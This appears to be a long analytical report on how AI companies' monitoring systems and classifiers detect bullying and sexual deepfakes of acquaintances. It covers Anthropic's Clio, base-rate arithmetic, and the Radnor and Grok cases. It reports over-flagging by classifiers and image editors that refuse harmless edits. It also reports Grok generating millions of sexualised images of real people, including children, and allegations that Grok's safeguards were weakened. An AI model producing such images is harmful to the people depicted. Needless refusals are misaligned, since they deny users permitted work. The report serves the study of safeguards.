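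Now suppose all twelve conversations are in the sample. Claude might summarise one as a request for humorous lyrics about a classmate's stammer. The summaries omit the names of the boy and the school, so they don't show that all twelve conversations are about the same person. The names are probably omitted in a safety run too, since Anthropic mentions dropping only the threshold and the final check. Clio also doesn't support analysis by location, which might otherwise have connected the three accounts.

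The next step groups the summaries by what the user asked for. The songs may well end up with birthday and wedding songs, the invented chats with fiction, and the announcements with parodies. If a cluster has about 100 conversations, as Anthropic assumes in its cost estimate, the five songs make up 5% of their cluster. Claude would see two or three of them among the 50 summaries it uses to name the cluster. Following its instructions, it would choose a name that fits the other 95, such as "Write funny personalised song lyrics", so analysts using either version of Clio would see nothing wrong.

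The twelve summaries could instead be unusual enough to form their own cluster. In a research run, Clio would almost certainly discard the cluster because it has only three accounts, although Anthropic doesn't publish the exact threshold. In a safety run, Clio would keep the cluster, perhaps under the name "Write mocking content about a classmate with a stammer", and authorised staff could open the conversations and find the boy's name.

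Somebody would still have to notice the cluster. A sample of a million conversations produces about 10,000 clusters of about 100 each, and the top levels of the hierarchy might show this one only as part of "creative writing". Staff can sort clusters by Claude's rating of how concerning the conversations are, on another scale from 1 to 5. The example given for a 4 is possible self-harm, and for a 5, an explicit threat of violence or illegal activity. A cruel song would probably get a 2 or a 3, which would put its cluster far down the list.

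A reviewer who did open the conversations might not be able to tell whether the pupils were bullying the boy or joking with him, because friends also write insulting songs for each other's birthdays. *Clio* says the system can't establish what a user intends or what happens after the conversation ends. The reviewer wouldn't see the pupils post the song in the class chat or the boy read it.

### Looking for the problem across many schools

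Clio is more promising for detecting harms that are small in every school but common overall. Suppose pupils in 5,000 classes do the same thing in the same week, on the service with 100 million conversations. At 12 conversations per class, that makes 60,000, and a sample of one million would include about 600 of them. This is enough to fill six clusters of average size, if the algorithm doesn't scatter them among clusters of harmless requests, such as those for birthday songs.

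Anthropic already has a way to reduce the scattering. Before the 2024 US elections, it had Claude judge whether each conversation in a sample had anything to do with US politics or voting, then ran Clio only on the ones Claude judged relevant. A company could instead have its model check whether the user seems to be ridiculing someone they know. Mocking requests would then make up much of what Clio sorts, and the clusters would show which kinds are common and whether the model complies with them.

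As with requests for fake nudes, such a pattern wouldn't identify any particular victim, but the company could use it to train its model to refuse similar requests. Users would lose little privacy, since analysts could learn all of this with the threshold switched on.

### How Clio compares with the classifiers

Anthropic also uses Clio to check its safety classifiers. It had Claude score 500,000 conversations from two weeks in the autumn of 2024 on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. It then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two measures rise and fall together perfectly. Each measure therefore accounts for only about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.5).

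The disagreements went in both directions:

| What the conversations were about | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| Advice on CVs and job applications | Often flagged them wrongly, perhaps because of the personal details |
| Programming questions related to security | Flagged several harmless clusters |
| Combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game | Often flagged them as harmful |
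| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed them |
| An "uncensored" novel with extreme sex and violence | Flagged 60% |
| Role-play with "sensitive themes" and no constraints | Flagged 31% |

For this comparison, Anthropic treated Claude's score as the correct answer. That is a reasonable shortcut, because Claude's ranking agreed well with the staff's in a separate check on 200 conversations (a correlation of 0.84). But the comparison can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share. If both rate a song about a boy's stammer as harmless, the comparison will count that rating as correct.

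A cluster's average score can also hide a few higher-scoring conversations. If 95 conversations in a cluster score 1 and the five songs score 3, the average is 1.1, which no one would investigate. Two of the gaps that Anthropic did find involve fiction and role-play, where it is hard to tell whether a user means any harm. It is just as hard to tell with an invented chat between two classmates, and such chats would probably be too rare to stand out.

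### What the companies' threat reports count

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish reports on the misuse they find, and these deal mainly with organised crime, hacking and propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven areas, which don't include bullying: cyber operations, influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

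Google's reports are narrower. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) focused on malicious software that uses AI while it runs. The May 2026 edition added software flaws that attackers found with AI, research on targets, influence operations and attacks on software suppliers. The November 2026 edition is about attacks that use AI agents.

The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cover romance scams, fake law firms, suspicious approaches to Americans and covert influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two networks of accounts that probably originated in China. The harassment it covers is aimed at public critics. Users in one network asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying, and the model refused to write personal attacks on him. The report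 mentions school bullying only as one of the topics on which users in the other network wanted assessments of public opinion.

OpenAI also uses the Breakout Scale to rate how much these operations achieved. The second network got the lowest rating, Category One, because its posts stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. That makes sense for propaganda, which does little if hardly anyone sees it. A fake in a class chat would get the same rating even if every person the victim knows had seen it.

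These companies may catch a pupil who is bullying a classmate without including the case in a threat report. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, which would exclude a cruel song. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) cover such bullying by prohibiting harassment, defamation and non-consensual intimate content. OpenAI (2025) also describes separate systems that block attempts to make sexual content involving minors and report users who try to upload such material. Those systems might therefore block or report a pupil who tried to use ChatGPT to make a fake nude of a classmate.

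AI companies' threat reports don't show how often the companies enforce their rules against harassment when the victim is a private person, but companies could publish this. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It could do the same for harassment and report how many of the targets seemed to be people the user knew. The count would be incomplete, since reviewers often can't tell who the target is, but it would show whether the company is looking for these cases.

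### Whether other safeguards fill the gap

Anthropic did not intend Clio to work alone. *Clio* describes the system as a supplement to the model's refusals and the classifiers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* reports that cases also come from the enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar mixture, in which automated tools flag an account or conversation and trained staff review it in context.

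This is a good defence of Clio, which wasn't built to find such cases, but a less convincing defence of the safeguards as a whole, because they aren't independent. Anthropic uses Clio to discover what its classifiers miss. If Clio groups mocking songs with birthday songs, Anthropic won't learn that the classifiers miss them too, unless it asks a targeted question like the one about elections.

AI companies are also less likely to receive outside tips about small-group harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp started an investigation of a Cambodian scam network. Staff at both companies investigate scams as part of their work and know how to reach each other. A teacher who finds a cruel song in a class chat usually doesn't know which company to contact, if any.

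Even a confirmed case might not lead to much. OpenAI can ban the user, but the song would remain in the class chat. The company also notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Humiliation would rarely meet that standard, just as it didn't seem urgent to the officials in Thibodaux.

A company could make Clio much better at finding the three pupils by analysing every conversation, keeping the names and working out which accounts belong to the same school. But this would create a searchable record of what children at each school tell a chatbot, including victims who turn to it for help, and a leak or a curious employee could do more damage than the song. It would be better for the model to decline to write the song. The model has to process the whole request anyway, including the boy's name and the fact that he is a classmate, so no one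 else needs to read it.

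## What a classifier can and cannot tell from one image or message

Instead of looking for patterns across many users, a company could run a classifier on every request and try to catch the abuse one item at a time. How well that works depends heavily on how rare the abuse is. If b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then:

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

The numerator, br, is the share of all items that are abusive and flagged. The denominator adds (1 − b)f, the share that are harmless but flagged.

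Take a service that handles 10 million image edits a day, 100 of which target somebody the user knows. With a recall of 90%, its classifier flags 90 of those 100. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless edits. Precision is 90 out of 10,090, or about 0.9%. All of these inputs are invented, so it is worth seeing how much the result depends on them:

| Change to the example | True flags | False flags | Precision |
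|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Base rate ten times higher (1,000 abusive edits) | 900 | About 10,000 | 8.3% |
| Base rate ten times lower (10 abusive edits) | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
| False-positive rate ten times higher (1%) | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| False-positive rate ten times lower (0.01%) | 90 | About 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Perfect recall | 100 | About 10,000 | 1.0% |

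Even if the classifier wrongly flagged a tenth as many harmless edits, more than nine in ten flags would still be wrong. Catching a larger share of the harmful edits would hardly help. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless edits.

Whether low precision matters depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only blocks the edit, a person who makes one harmless edit a day loses one about every three years, which is a small price. If staff spend a minute on each flagged picture, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A large company could afford that, but its staff would look at 10,000 harmless private pictures a day to find 90 abusive ones. If each flag led to a call to a school or the police, the result would be intolerable. (Software that scans pupils' school accounts, as in Lawrence, Kansas, faces the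 same arithmetic.)

The formula also assumes that someone can eventually tell which flags were right. That is easy for some kinds of content, but for others nobody at the company could do it.

### Sexual images of children

A sexual image of a child is forbidden whatever the context, so the classifier only has to judge from the image itself whether it is sexual and whether the person in it is a child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues include edited photographs of real children in their definition of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, so fakes like the ones in Lancaster count.

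A classifier can detect sexual images of children much more easily than it can find every edit that targets an acquaintance. Very few harmless edits look like a sexual image of a child, so the false-positive rate can be far lower. To find every edit that targets an acquaintance, the classifier would have to separate cruel birthday pictures from millions of kind ones.

Image editors seem to recognise nudity better than other risks. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired 660 images, half harmless and half unsafe, with nine instructions each. A third of the instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness; a third asked for a safer version of the picture; and a third were openly harmful. They gave all 5,940 pairs to four systems, including one from Google and one from OpenAI.

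In the sexual category, OpenAI's system carried out 60% of the edits to harmless images but only 15% of the edits to unsafe ones. For Google's system, the figures were 65% and 24%. In the hateful category, OpenAI's rates were almost the same, at 66% for harmless images and 68% for unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the categories differ because developers have used nudity detectors for more than a decade, while hatred depends more on context.

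The category covers nudity and sexual acts in general, so the test doesn't show how well these systems judge age. Judging age is probably harder, since many victims are teenagers and nobody can tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 18. A company can avoid the problem by refusing sexual edits of anyone who might be under 18. It would then wrongly refuse some adults who look young, but that is a much smaller harm than a fake nude of a 17-year-old.

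### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety document for an earlier version of its image generator, reports the share of forbidden images that the company's safeguards caught. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce such images, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke the rules. The check on images caught 598 of these (87%), and adding the check on the request raised the total to 658 (96%). When the model reasoned before drawing, it produced forbidden images less often, but the two checks together caught only 87.5% of them.

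The newer version also checks the uploaded picture and the instruction together for malicious edits. This matters because a photo of a girl at the beach and a request to change her clothes can each seem harmless alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that, for the main model, 0.5% of hostile sexual prompts still led to an unsafe image that the user would have seen. The rate was 1.6% for hostile prompts in a mixed category called "Other", which includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people.

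The gap is wider than it looks, because most of the "Other" prompts produced a safe picture. Excluding prompts that produced safe pictures, about one in 170 sexual prompts got an unsafe image past the safeguards, compared with about one in 16 "Other" prompts. This fits the idea that nudity is easier to detect than humiliation. But "Other" also includes religious satire and attempts to get around the rules, so the rate for compromising pictures of real people could be higher or lower.

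Neither document gives a false-positive rate, and OpenAI stresses that its test prompts are not typical of what users ask for. Readers therefore cannot calculate from these documents how many ordinary users the safeguards wrongly stop.

The test by Yang and colleagues gives rough false-positive rates for two older systems. Google's system refused about 11% of harmless edits to harmless pictures that touched on a sensitive theme, and OpenAI's refused about 7%. On 200 everyday photographs, the rates were 3.6% and 0.7%. The false-positive rate therefore depends a lot on what people upload, as Anthropic also found when it compared its classifiers with Clio. Even the lowest rate, 0.7%, is seven times the 0.1% in the example above. With 10 million edits, it would mean about 70,000 false flags and a precision of 0.13%.

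### Sexual images of adults

Whether a sexual image of an adult wrongs the person shown depends on consent, which a classifier can't determine from the image alone. Suppose one woman asks an image editor for a nude version of her own photograph, and another woman's colleague makes the same request with a similar photograph of her, without her consent. Only the second request wrongs anyone, though the two results may look equally realistic and sexual.

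A classifier that receives the same input twice must give the same answer both times, so if one request is acceptable and the other isn't, it will get one of them wrong. More training examples or a larger model would not change that, because the company needs information that the image doesn't contain.

Jiao and colleagues recommend checking that the person shown has agreed, which they call consent verification for depiction. For example, a service could require her to take a live picture of her face before it edits her photograph. This would stop the colleague, but a controlling partner could pressure her into it. The company would also hold a record linking her face to a sexual image, and a leak would be disastrous. She might also agree to the picture but not to her boyfriend sending it to her workplace, and the editing service would never see him send it.

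A simpler rule is to refuse all sexual edits of recognisable real people. The classifier then only has to detect nudity and a real face, and doesn't have to judge whether the person consented. The rule also blocks adults who want such pictures of themselves, though they can still take them with a camera.

A messaging app can't adopt the same rule so easily, because it would also block the nude pictures that adults willingly send each other. Its classifier can detect that a picture is a nude, and perhaps that AI made it, but the woman shown may have made it herself, so the app would have to rely on a complaint from her.

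### Mocking pictures and rumours

A stranger who saw a picture of a fifteen-year-old girl smiling and holding a baby would take her for a babysitter or an older sister. But if there were a rumour in her class that she had missed a month of school because she was pregnant, a boy could post the picture in the class chat without a caption, and her classmates would connect it to the rumour.

The harm depends on who she is, who will see the picture and what those people already believe. The company might learn her name if the boy types it, and could perhaps guess the audience if he mentions his class. But only about thirty teenagers know the rumour, and the boy has no reason to explain it to an image editor, so even a careful human reviewer with the full request would approve the picture.

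A filter could catch a mocking picture of a teenager with a baby only by blocking pictures of teenagers with babies in general, including harmless ones. A company can use a broad rule for sexual images because almost everything it blocks is either wrong or easy to do without. But mocking pictures look like birthday cards, team posters and jokes between friends, so any rule broad enough to stop them would make the tool useless for ordinary people.

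The same is true of text. "Nice shoes" can be a compliment or the latest in a series of insults. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) lists sarcasm, humour that excludes somebody and subtle manipulation among the forms of bullying that classifiers detect poorly when their training examples are out of date.

### Adding the surrounding conversation

One response is to give the classifier more context. Hoque, Deb Nath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BenCoDiC*, using 50,250 captions, comments and replies from Bengali political news videos on YouTube. They trained six language models to recognise bullying, once on each text alone and once on the text with its context. A comment's context was the video's caption, and a reply's context was the caption and the comment above it.

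Context helped every model, but only by 0.48 to 0.84 percentage points on a score that combines precision and recall. The best model went from 82.8 to 83.5 out of 100. In one case, a model classified the reply "Right" as bullying only when it was given the comment that the reply endorsed. In other cases, adding context caused errors. For example, the model correctly classified the comment "false" as harmless until the caption was included.

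The gain may be small because these were strangers insulting politicians, often openly, and most of the texts had only a caption as context. The small gain doesn't show that context matters little among people who know each other. About 60% of the texts were also bullying. At that base rate, the example classifier from the start of this section would have a precision of over 99.9%, so results on such data are almost no help in estimating how many false alarms the models would cause in ordinary use.

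*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) covers messages much closer to small-group harm. The researchers tested classifiers on 7,525 Instagram direct messages that 26 adolescents aged 12 to 18 had received and donated. Human labellers had judged 40 of these to be harassment, a base rate of 0.53%.

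| Classifier | What it read | Harassing messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large language model that checked its own flags | The message and the 50 before it | 24 of 40 | 109 of 7,485 | 18% |
| A standard toxicity classifier | The message alone | 13 of 40 | 135 of 7,485 | 9% |

The language model was better on both counts, but it was also different and much larger, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the conversation. The researchers also refined its instructions over dozens of rounds using its results on the same labelled messages, so those results probably overstate how well it would do on new ones. The 16 messages it missed included indirect insults, such as one calling all of a girl's pictures hideous.

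Some of the donors had a history of suicide attempts or cyberbullying, so harassment may be more common in their messages than in most teenagers'. If harassment made up one message in 10,000, a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate would be right about only 0.4% of the messages it flagged.

People found the task hard too. Two labellers read each message along with the ten before it, and they agreed on 97.2% of the 14,604 messages. But almost all the messages were harmless, so two people who flagged a few at random would also have agreed nearly every time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.11 out of 1. A third person had to settle roughly 400 disagreements. Lu and colleagues could therefore measure recall only against labels of harm that two reasonable readers often disputed.

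### When friends talk to each other

Language models are also more likely to flag a harmless message if it uses words like "you" often, a mistake that could be especially common in a class chat. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, label 1.25 million news-site comments that human raters had judged. Among comments the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

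To check that the word "you" was responsible, Yue and Vance replaced it and left the rest of each comment unchanged. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Across a sample of about 60,000 comments, this change lowered the share of harmless comments that Haiku flagged from 18.8% to 15.8%.

People judged replies very differently when they could see the context. Raters who could see the comment being answered called 1.2% of a set of replies toxic, while the original raters, who couldn't see it, had called 7.2% of them toxic. The two groups were different people, but the likely explanation is that many replies seem rude only when read without the comment they answer.

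Haiku didn't benefit in the same way. Even when it could read the comment above, it flagged a larger share of harmless replies as an exchange went on. When both comments addressed somebody, it flagged 36% of harmless replies at the first level of a thread and 50% at the fifth level or deeper.

Group chats consist largely of long exchanges between people who say "you" to each other, so a company that measured its false-positive rate on news comments or public posts might find a much higher rate among friends. Haiku was answering a general question about toxicity here. A company could train a dedicated classifier to avoid this mistake, but only if it knew about the problem.

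### What account history adds

A company can see everything an account has done, which may restore some of the context missing from a single item. For example, a user who uploads photographs of dozens of different young people, one after another, looks more suspicious than a user who uploads one.

Repetition really can help, at least against prolific abusers. Suppose 200,000 accounts make 50 edits each, which adds up to 10 million, and use the same classifier as before, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The company can act on an account after one flag, or wait for two or three. The table compares two ways in which the 100 abusive edits could be spread over the accounts, if the classifier's errors are independent of each other:

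| Flags required | Innocent accounts flagged | If two users make 50 abusive edits each | If 100 users make one abusive edit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | About 9,800 | Catches both | Catches about 90 |
| Two | About 240 | Catches both | Catches about 4 |
| Three | About 4 | Catches both | Probably catches none |

Waiting for three flags removes nearly all the false alarms and still catches both prolific users, so it could have stopped the boys in Lancaster if they mostly used one service. But it misses a pupil who makes a single fake of a classmate, which can still do terrible harm.

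In practice the errors wouldn't be independent. A swimming coach who edits team photos uploads pictures of teenagers in swimsuits every time, and whatever made the classifier flag the first one will probably make it flag the next ones. If only one account in 1,000 belongs to somebody like her, that is 200 innocent people, and nearly all of them could reach three flags. Similarly, somebody who writes bluntly to friends may trigger a text classifier repeatedly.

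The number of different faces is an even weaker signal by itself. Yearbook editors, school photographers, drama teachers designing posters, and parents running a football club's website all upload photographs of hundreds of pupils. They probably far outnumber the users making fakes of a whole class. If 20,000 accounts on a service upload dozens of young faces in a month and 100 of those accounts are abusive, 99.5% of the users flagged by this signal are innocent.

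The signal is much stronger when combined with what the user asks for. A yearbook editor crops the pictures and fixes the lighting, and has no reason to ask for nudes. If a user uploads pictures of forty girls and repeatedly asks for sexual versions, there is almost no innocent explanation. The classifier for sexual images should already have blocked those requests, but staff can still see from the history that this was not a single mistake and that there may be forty victims to find.

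Mocking pictures have no comparable second signal. A yearbook editor may well make a joke picture of every pupil in the year, with captions such as "most likely to miss the bus". The editor's account history would look worse than that of a bully who makes one picture of one boy, with a caption that only his class understands.

There is little direct evidence on how much history helps. *Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a user's past comments improved the detection of cyberbullying. Its own experiment, on 153,144 Twitter replies, tested details of the target's account, such as the number of followers. These details predicted abuse very poorly by themselves, and combining them with the text barely improved on the text alone. However, the labels came from an automatic tool that scores a message's wording, so account details had little chance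 to improve the predictions. The study also didn't test the sender's history, which is what a company would want to use.

*Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), a survey of the field, lists both models of individual users and privacy-preserving systems as work that researchers still need to do. These goals conflict. To notice that an account has uploaded photos of dozens of different young people, a company must compare their faces, which means running face recognition on children who never used the service. It would have to do this to the photos uploaded for every yearbook to find the few accounts that are preparing something harmful.

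If a company does use the count, it should start with something mild, such as asking what the pictures are for. A yearbook editor could answer in a minute, whereas suspending the account the week before the printer's deadline could leave the school without a yearbook.

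## A phone app in Radnor and Grok on X

Sexual images of real people are among the easiest kinds of abuse for an AI company to block, if it chooses to. In December 2025, a boy at Radnor High School, near Philadelphia, allegedly used a phone app to make sexual videos of five girls in his year, but the police never saw a video. Late that month, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, and by 12 January Britain's online safety regulator had opened an investigation.

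### What happened in Radnor

The boy told friends on Snapchat that he had spent $250 on a subscription to the app through Apple's App Store, according to 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart*. He was writing from a school-issued device. His parents had taken away his phone, but he had admitted only to spending the money. The app animates still photographs, and the local police chief said it carried an 18+ label (O'Halloran, 2025, *New details about reported AI-generated video of Radnor High School students*). The boy was in ninth grade, so he was probably 14 or 15.

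On the evening of 2 December, other boys told the girls about the videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026) reports that one boy in the Snapchat conversation wrote, "Nobody tell their parents." The girls told them anyway, and the parents emailed the school the next morning. The boy did not go to school that day, but the girls did, and one said everyone was staring at her. In another message, one of the girls said the boy's friends were now denying that they had seen anything.

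The school responded much faster than the one in Lancaster. The district says it contacted the police and child welfare authorities on the day it spoke with the families. But the parents object to how the school treated their daughters. They say a male assistant principal interviewed the girls alone, although the parents had asked the school to contact them first. O'Halloran (2026) reports in *Mom, they think I'm lying* that one girl called her mother in tears. Another mother says the principal told her daughter it was the boys' word against hers.

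The parents say police told them the boy had admitted making videos of the girls dancing in thong bikinis. The girls had heard that the videos showed them naked. By then the app and any videos were gone from his phone. One mother doubted his account because she didn't think a 14-year-old boy would report a video of girls in bikinis. Her doubt is reasonable, but it can't establish what the videos showed.

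On 16 January 2026 the district told families that a student had used an app to make images of classmates "move and dance". The message, which the police chief also signed, said that no evidence shared with the police showed anything inappropriate. A week later the police announced that they had charged a juvenile with harassment after investigating possible sexualised AI images of "numerous juveniles". Parents say the charge came two days before the district's message, according to FOX 29's *Radnor school board faces criticism over response to AI student videos*.

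The message may have been literally true, since nobody had given the police a video. But the boy's reported admission was also evidence, and most parents would call a fake video of a ninth-grader dancing in a thong inappropriate. Families who read the message probably concluded that the girls had spread a false rumour. The charge may have been harassment rather than a more serious offence because the police could prove little without the videos.

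### Evidence the police didn't request

The parents say the police never subpoenaed the app's operator or any social media company. In a similar case nearby, boys at a middle school in the Council Rock district told their principal in March 2025 about fake nudes of classmates, and parents say the school waited five days before it called the police. The police there then subpoenaed Snapchat, which helped them obtain images and learn that a second boy was involved. Parents there count 11 victims.

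The operator of the Radnor app might have kept no records, or might have ignored a subpoena. Still, asking would have taken little effort and wouldn't have exposed any other pupil's messages. The boy's subscription could also have helped the police identify his account.

The parents took their complaints to the school board and then, at a public discussion on 19 March, to Governor Josh Shapiro. They asked for better training, more accountability for offenders and clear guidance on whom to call. Shapiro said the state's approach had a gap and promised to ask the Department of Education to look into school standards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Their kids were victimized by AI deepfakes* (2026). WHYY's *Real world consequences* reports that one mother said they should have gone directly to the police. But the police in Radnor had the case early, and the parents still lacked an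 investigation that went beyond the boy's phone.

In April the board banned the use of AI to make, share or request sexualised content of another person without consent, and classed it as sexual harassment. But the district had earlier declined to open a harassment investigation under Title IX because the conduct had happened off campus, even though a video made at home can still harm a girl at school. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district has banned ‘nonconsensual use of generative AI’* (2026) reports that the new rules left the district's authority over off-campus conduct unclear.

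### How outsiders counted Grok's images

Grok has its own account on X. Anyone could reply to a person's photograph, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the edited picture in the same thread. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that tagged Grok. Of these, 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person tagging Grok wasn't the author of the original post. Not all the posts asked for pictures, but a woman could easily find a sexualised version of herself under her own photo.

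Use of the feature surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls X, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Bouchaud, the Times, the researcher Genevieve Oh and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, each separately estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. Oh tracked Grok's account for a day, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports. The CCDH took a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's totals.

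| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | An AI model sorted 20,000 images; a manual check covered 100 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | An analysis of the images Grok posted | About 6,700 suggestive or undressed images an hour |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images; reporters checked a selection | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
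| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | A random sample of 20,000, scaled up to 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children |

The last two totals differ partly because the Times counted only women, while CCDH also counted men and children. CCDH's definition included people in swimwear. None of these methods could establish whether the person shown had agreed, and some users were editing pictures of themselves.

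The figure for children is much less certain than the overall total. It rests on 101 images in the sample, so by chance alone the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. In an earlier, non-random collection of the same size, Bouchaud identified only 30 images of young-looking women or girls in minimal clothing. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. CCDH's category was broad, so some of them may not meet the legal definition. But even a few thousand would be an appalling number for one product to generate in 11 days.

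### How the company and regulators responded

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it restricted the feature further and said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes the change as applying where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

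The Times and CCDH published the largest counts on 22 January, too late to have caused these changes. Oh's figure appeared the day before the first restriction and may have added to the pressure. Victims, journalists and officials could also see the images for themselves. Public posting therefore let people see that abuse was happening and let researchers show how much there was.

Regulators have been slower to decide cases than to open them. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October, with no provisional findings. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a separate problem with age checks for pornography. The European Commission is also investigating X.

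In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company. The states allege that it misled consumers about Grok's safety and deliberately weakened the chatbot's safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). They also allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*).

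### Who the victims are suing

A class action against the same AI company, now called SpaceXAI, began with three plaintiffs and gained two more in July 2026. One of the new plaintiffs, a girl, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from a photo of her at age 11. According to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026), she also alleges that the images were then shared online and that Grok was chosen because it was less restrictive than other tools.

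If this is true, the company had thousands of chances to stop him, and any system that reviews accounts should flag 7,000 sexual images of one child.

The class action also names Stability AI, the company behind an early version of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. The plaintiffs say the company trained the model on data that included explicit material, released it without adequate safeguards, and later weakened stronger protections after users complained. Stability AI is further removed from the abuse than SpaceXAI, which runs Grok itself and can refuse a request. But a company can't recall a model once it has been released for download, which is all the more reason to make it safe before release.

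SpaceXAI has tried to put responsibility on its users. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The man may well deserve to be sued, but the company is still responsible for failing to block images it should have blocked.

To name an AI company in a lawsuit, plaintiffs have to know which tool made the image. The Lancaster families have had to sue ten unidentified AI companies, whereas anyone who saw Grok's replies on X knew that Grok had made the pictures.

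### Why nobody could count the Radnor videos

In Radnor, a few boys had apparently seen the videos, Apple had a record of a payment, and the app's operator may have had the files. No researcher could have sampled any of this. Even a perfect classifier run on every public post on X would have found nothing. The case reached the public only because the girls told their parents and the parents kept complaining.

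A perfect count would also have made Radnor look trivial, since five victims would disappear in the rounding of CCDH's 3 million.

Some of the people in Grok's pictures may also have known the users who requested the images. Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's collection showed a recognisable public figure, so most victims were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. The counts don't show whether a user who had Grok undress a woman in a picture was a stranger or a classmate.

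X's restrictions could also make the remaining abuse harder to measure. If someone makes an image in Grok's private app and sends it to a group chat, it never appears in a collection of public replies. A fall in the public count therefore doesn't prove that abuse fell by the same amount. To find out, regulators would need company records that outside researchers usually can't get.

### Where the supply of such tools can be interrupted

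A nudification tool depends on many other businesses. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind sexual deepfakes and sorts them into 11 categories with five roles. The table lists ways to interrupt these roles and the likely limits of each.

| Role | Technologies | What could interrupt it | Likely limit |
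|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training data, AI models, and the apps and sites people use to reach them | Developers filter the data, and operators refuse requests | Others can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model |
| Distribution | Messaging apps, social networks and dedicated sites | Operators block or remove images | The image already exists |
| Discovery | Online communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores | Companies refuse to list or promote the tools | A supplier can describe its tool as an ordinary photo editor |
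| Infrastructure | Platforms for sharing code and models, and critical services such as web hosting | Providers close the supplier's account | The supplier moves to another provider |
| Payment | Payment processors | Processors refuse the supplier's business | Free tools don't need them |

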